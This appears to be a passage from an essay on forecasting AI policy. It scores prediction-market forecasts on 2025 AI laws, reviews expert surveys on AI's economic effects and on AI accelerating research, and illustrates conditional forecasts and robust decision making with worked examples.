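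State legislatures were more active. In *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, about a dozen traders at one point put the chance at 47%. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. New York's legislature had passed its own AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June, but it still had to go to the governor. Users of Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) put the bill's chances at 59% soon after the question opened in late November, up from 31% the day before, and the bill later became law.

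| Question | Earlier forecast | Brier score | Later forecast | Brier score | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law in 2025 (Metaculus) | 65% | 0.42 | 5% | 0.0025 | No |
| Federal AI law in 2025 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | | | 1% | 0.0001 | No |
| Broad new export controls in 2025 | 55% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.0025 | No |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 47% | 0.28 | | | Yes |
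| New York's RAISE Act | 31% | 0.47 | 59% | 0.17 | Yes |

The very low scores in the fifth column are less impressive than they look, because it is easy to predict in December that Congress will not pass a major law by New Year. Users of Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) gave a 3% chance to a Senate ban on state AI rules, but that figure dates from at least a month after the question opened on 6 June. By then the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, as the State of AI Report's *Federal vs state AI regulation* describes.

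All four earlier forecasts scored worse than a constant 50% would have. They came from small or new crowds at arbitrary moments, so this is weak evidence that crowds are bad at forecasting AI laws. The crowds overestimated the chance of federal measures and underestimated the chance of state laws. Giving every new federal measure 5% from the start would have easily beaten the early crowds, but the same rule would have done badly on the state laws, scoring about 0.90 on each.

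A sensible base rate for the RAISE Act would have been the share of passed bills that New York governors sign, which is very different from the share of introduced bills that become law. Choosing between the two takes some political knowledge, and a panel can probably help with that choice. To show that it does, organisers would need to compare forecasts made months ahead with suitable base rates for many more bills.

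A forecasting question about a bill can be hard to resolve even after the bill is signed. Traders in Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York* argued about whether the final text was still the same bill, because the governor and legislature had agreed to changes. The market's creator gave both versions to two AI models, and both classified them as the same bill.

Forecasts without probabilities are harder to score. The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S* grades 141 predictions by 68 specialists, and those about regulation had the highest average grade of the ten categories, 7.4 out of 10. Some of the accurate ones predicted that Congress would do nothing, which is usually safe to predict. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that President Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would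 find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state laws in December, the Court had not ruled on it, and the report graded its own prediction as "partial". If the order had a 60% chance of being issued and the Court had a 25% chance of then striking it down, the whole prediction had a 15% chance of coming true. The "partial" grade gives credit for the likelier half without showing how unlikely the whole prediction was.

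Forecasts for 2026 are nearly due. In the middle of the year, 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance of yes on Metaculus' question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. This condition is much easier to meet than one that requires a new law, because a president can sign an executive order without Congress.

### What would follow?

A panel can also forecast what would happen if AI advanced quickly or slowly, or if a government adopted some policy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble those in the expert panel's first survey. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

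The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the experts invited finished it. The median economist's forecasts were:

| | Slow AI progress | Overall forecast | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |
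| Median household income after inflation, 2050 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Average life satisfaction from 0 to 10, 2050 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Both figures are far below the 30% that some researchers have discussed. The economists were cautious because electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise measured productivity, and because they expected an ageing population and shortages of chips and energy to slow growth.

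People who argue about AI and the economy might disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy once it has. Karger and colleagues separated the two by dividing the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
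| Disagreement between economists about those effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth, disagreement about effects was roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. The economists did disagree about progress, with a quarter giving the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. This hardly affected their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A scenario with a 14% chance (the economists' average) that adds one point contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12 to the variance. The total variance was 1.494² ≈ 2.23, so the scenario accounts for about 5% of it. If a group expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth, the scenario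 would account for nearly all of the variance.

The split is also less clean than it looks in the table. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may be imagining different levels of AI capability, one just above the threshold and one far beyond it, so part of their apparent disagreement about the economy may be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking than in robotics. They also had to drop 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the probabilities were inconsistent. And the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to the past.

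An organiser who wants to reduce disagreement about AI's economic effects would probably learn more from a panel on how companies adopt technology than from another panel on when AI will reach a given level of ability.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in a pilot survey with far fewer people. They asked 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters whether AI might start to speed up AI research. The event they considered was a two-year period before 2029 in which "effective compute" grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, so it grows fourfold if a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result.

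The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants imagined that by 2027 AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median moved to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which closed most of the gap. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, changed few forecasts because many participants already expected them.

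The two groups still disagreed widely about how faster research would affect the world. They forecast four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same.

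The medians are fragile because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. They still give some guidance on which tests to build, since a test of month-long research projects would apparently change more minds than another test of day-long ones.

### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

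Officials can be badly misled about what a law would achieve if they ask for two conditional forecasts, one assuming that the law passes and one assuming that it does not, and treat the difference as the law's effect. This can happen even if both forecasts are perfect.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is highly dangerous. Legislators see some of the warning signs, so a safety law has an 80% chance of passing if the danger is high and a 10% chance if it is low. The law reduces the chance of serious harm from 50% to 30% if the danger is high, and from 5% to 3% if it is low.

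The law passes with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. In two-thirds of those cases (0.16 out of 0.24) the danger is high, so the chance of harm given the law is

2/3 × 30% + 1/3 × 3% = 21%.

The law fails with probability 0.76, and the danger is high in only about 5% of those cases (0.04 out of 0.76). The chance of harm without the law is therefore about

0.053 × 50% + 0.947 × 5% ≈ 7.4%.

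A well-informed panel would correctly report that serious harm is almost three times as likely if the law passes. This is because the law's passage is evidence that the danger is high, just as admission to intensive care is evidence that a patient is seriously ill. An official who mistook the difference for the law's effect would vote against a law that cuts the risk by 40% at every level of danger.

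To find the effect, the panel has to compare the same mixture of dangers with and without the law:

| | Danger high (20%) | Danger low (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody can pass the law | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Harm if the law passes whatever the danger | 30% | 3% | 8.4% |

Organisers can ask panellists to estimate the harm separately at each level of danger, as in the table, or to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. Karger and colleagues did something close to the second when they described six economic policies, from retraining for displaced workers to a federal job guarantee, and told participants to ignore the political conditions under which each might pass. The median economist expected retraining to add 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2030, and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to leave growth unchanged and shrink the labour force.

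Many participants thought that rapid AI progress would make a basic income more likely. Without the instruction, a forecast of employment "if the United States adopts a basic income" would therefore have been largely a forecast of employment after rapid AI progress.

The same problem affects comparisons between AI scenarios. The median economist expected the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower after rapid AI progress than after slow progress. Among about 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap is not purely the effect of AI.

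Even when the question is worded well, the answer cannot be fully checked. In the example, the law has a 76% chance of failing, and if it fails, the organisers must discard every forecast that assumed it would pass. If it passes, they can score the 21% forecast, but they never see what would have happened without the law. The policy-by-policy forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend are therefore harder to verify than unconditional ones, and a panel's good record of predicting whether bills pass is little reason to trust its forecasts of what those bills would do.

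### Looking for options that hold up

If the panel cannot agree on the probability of high danger, and no test will settle it before the vote, robust decision making offers a way to choose a policy. Researchers at RAND developed the method, and planners have used it mostly for problems such as water supply and coastal flooding, where nobody knows what the climate will be like in fifty years. The AI example below is invented.

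Planners begin by listing options. Here a government could do nothing, require licences for advanced AI models now, or monitor the models and require licences only if a warning sign appears. Then the planners work out how each option would turn out in many different futures. A real study uses a computer model and may run thousands of futures that vary in a dozen ways, but three are enough to show the idea. The figures are total losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of the policy:

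| Future | Do nothing | Licences now | Monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is low | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| Danger is high, and the warning comes in time | 100 | 60 | 67 |
| Danger is high, and no warning comes | 100 | 60 | 102 |

Next, the planners look for the futures in which each option fails. Doing nothing fails whenever the danger is high. Monitoring does well except when the danger is high and no warning comes. When there are thousands of futures, analysts use statistical software to find the combinations of conditions in which an option fails.

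Planners can measure failure by regret, the gap between an option's loss and the smallest loss any option would bring in that future. The largest regret is 40 for doing nothing, 18 for licences and 42 for monitoring. Licences therefore have the smallest worst-case regret, though they bring a substantial loss in every future.

The planners can then use these results to design better policies. Since monitoring fails only when the warning does not come, they might fund more outside testing, or license only the few most capable models while they wait. They add the new options to the table and repeat the analysis.

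Probabilities can enter at the end, when rough estimates may be enough. If warnings come in time in half of cases, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of high danger is below about 11%, licensing now when it is above about 40%, and monitoring in between. If warnings always come in time, the thresholds are about 6% and 70%. Panellists who put the chance at 15% and 35% disagree by more than a factor of two, but on these figures both should prefer monitoring. An official can use the thresholds to see whether the panel's disagreement affects the decision, and whether it would be more useful to ask about the danger or the warning system.

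Sarma and colleagues give similar advice about artificial general intelligence in their review for RAND, although they do not test options in simulated futures. They suggest that governments use forecasts to build scenarios, instead of arguing about exact probabilities and optimising for one date. They want agencies to prepare for several AI futures, including ones in which general AI arrives soon, just as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want agencies to choose triggers for changing course, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

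They propose using different evidence to time different policies. The timing of safety measures should depend on what AI systems can do, while help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible. Investment in innovation should continue regardless of when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

This seems better than planning for a median date that could be off by decades. But a trigger works only if somebody notices it in time, which the table lists as the weak point of monitoring. In May 2026, METR's tasks could reliably measure only up to 16 hours of work, far short of a trigger set at several weeks. Sarma and colleagues concede that if general AI comes within one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation may come too late.

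A more fundamental objection is that planners bring probabilities back in when they choose the futures. Suppose someone adds a future in which the danger is low and licensing drives AI companies abroad, with losses of 5 for doing nothing, 65 for licences and 7 for monitoring. The largest regret for licences rises from 18 to 60, and doing nothing now has the smallest, at 40, so the advice changes from licences to doing nothing. To decide whether to include that future, planners have to judge whether it is likely enough to matter. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible", which is also a judgment of probability. An analyst who instead counts the share of futures in which an option does well is treating them all as equally likely.

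The method does need probabilities, as the objection says, but its defenders can reply that rough ones are enough. Deciding whether a future is likely enough to examine is easier than deciding between 15% and 35%, and anyone who reads the list of futures can see what the planners left out. This is an advantage for many AI policies. It helps much less with extinction, because experts disagree about whether the probability is large enough to consider at all, and a single row with an enormous loss would outweigh everything else in the table.

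### How much risk is acceptable?

Even if a panel knew every probability, the official would still have to decide how much avoiding the harm is worth. In the earlier example, the law reduces the chance of serious harm from 14% to 8.4%, or by 5.6 percentage points. It is worth its cost to anyone who values avoiding the harm at more than about 18 times that cost (1/0.056 ≈ 18). Someone who puts the value at 10 times the cost would therefore oppose the law, while someone who puts it at 50 times would support it. Both can accept the same forecasts, and no expert could show that either is mistaken.

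The economists' forecasts present a choice of this kind. The typical household would earn about $8,000 a year more after rapid AI progress than after slow progress, but workers would get a smaller share of what the economy produces, fewer adults would have or be looking for work, and people would be slightly less satisfied with their lives. An economist knows more than most people about how likely this combination is, but that knowledge does not make the economist a better judge of whether it is a good exchange.

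Karger and colleagues asked participants what effects they expected from six policies and, separately, whether they supported them. Economists thought the job guarantee would raise the share of adults in the labour force the most, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor the share of adults in the labour force, but 62.3% supported it. The two groups' economic forecasts differed only modestly, so that difference does not explain why the public was about four times as likely to support a job guarantee.

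Some of that gap may still be about facts. The survey asked about each policy's effect on growth and the labour force, and economists may also have been thinking of budget costs or badly run programmes. If so, the public would have reason to listen to them. Experts can also point out conflicts in a person's preferences, such as demanding near-perfect safety from AI while accepting far greater dangers from cars. The person might then tolerate more risk from AI, want safer roads, or answer that they chose to drive but did not choose to live with AI.

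Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently even if they accept the same forecast. The same can happen on AI panels, because many members work for AI companies or have built careers on studying AI's dangers. They can still serve as forecasters, since organisers can score their forecasts, but nobody can score their tolerance for risk, and most of the people who would be harmed are not on the panel.

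If an organiser asks experts only whether a law should pass, each answer combines a forecast, a view of the law's effects and a tolerance for risk. Two experts may both say "no" for different reasons, one because they think the danger is small and the other because they think the law would be useless. Asking about each part separately takes longer, but it lets legislators combine the panel's probabilities with their own voters' values.
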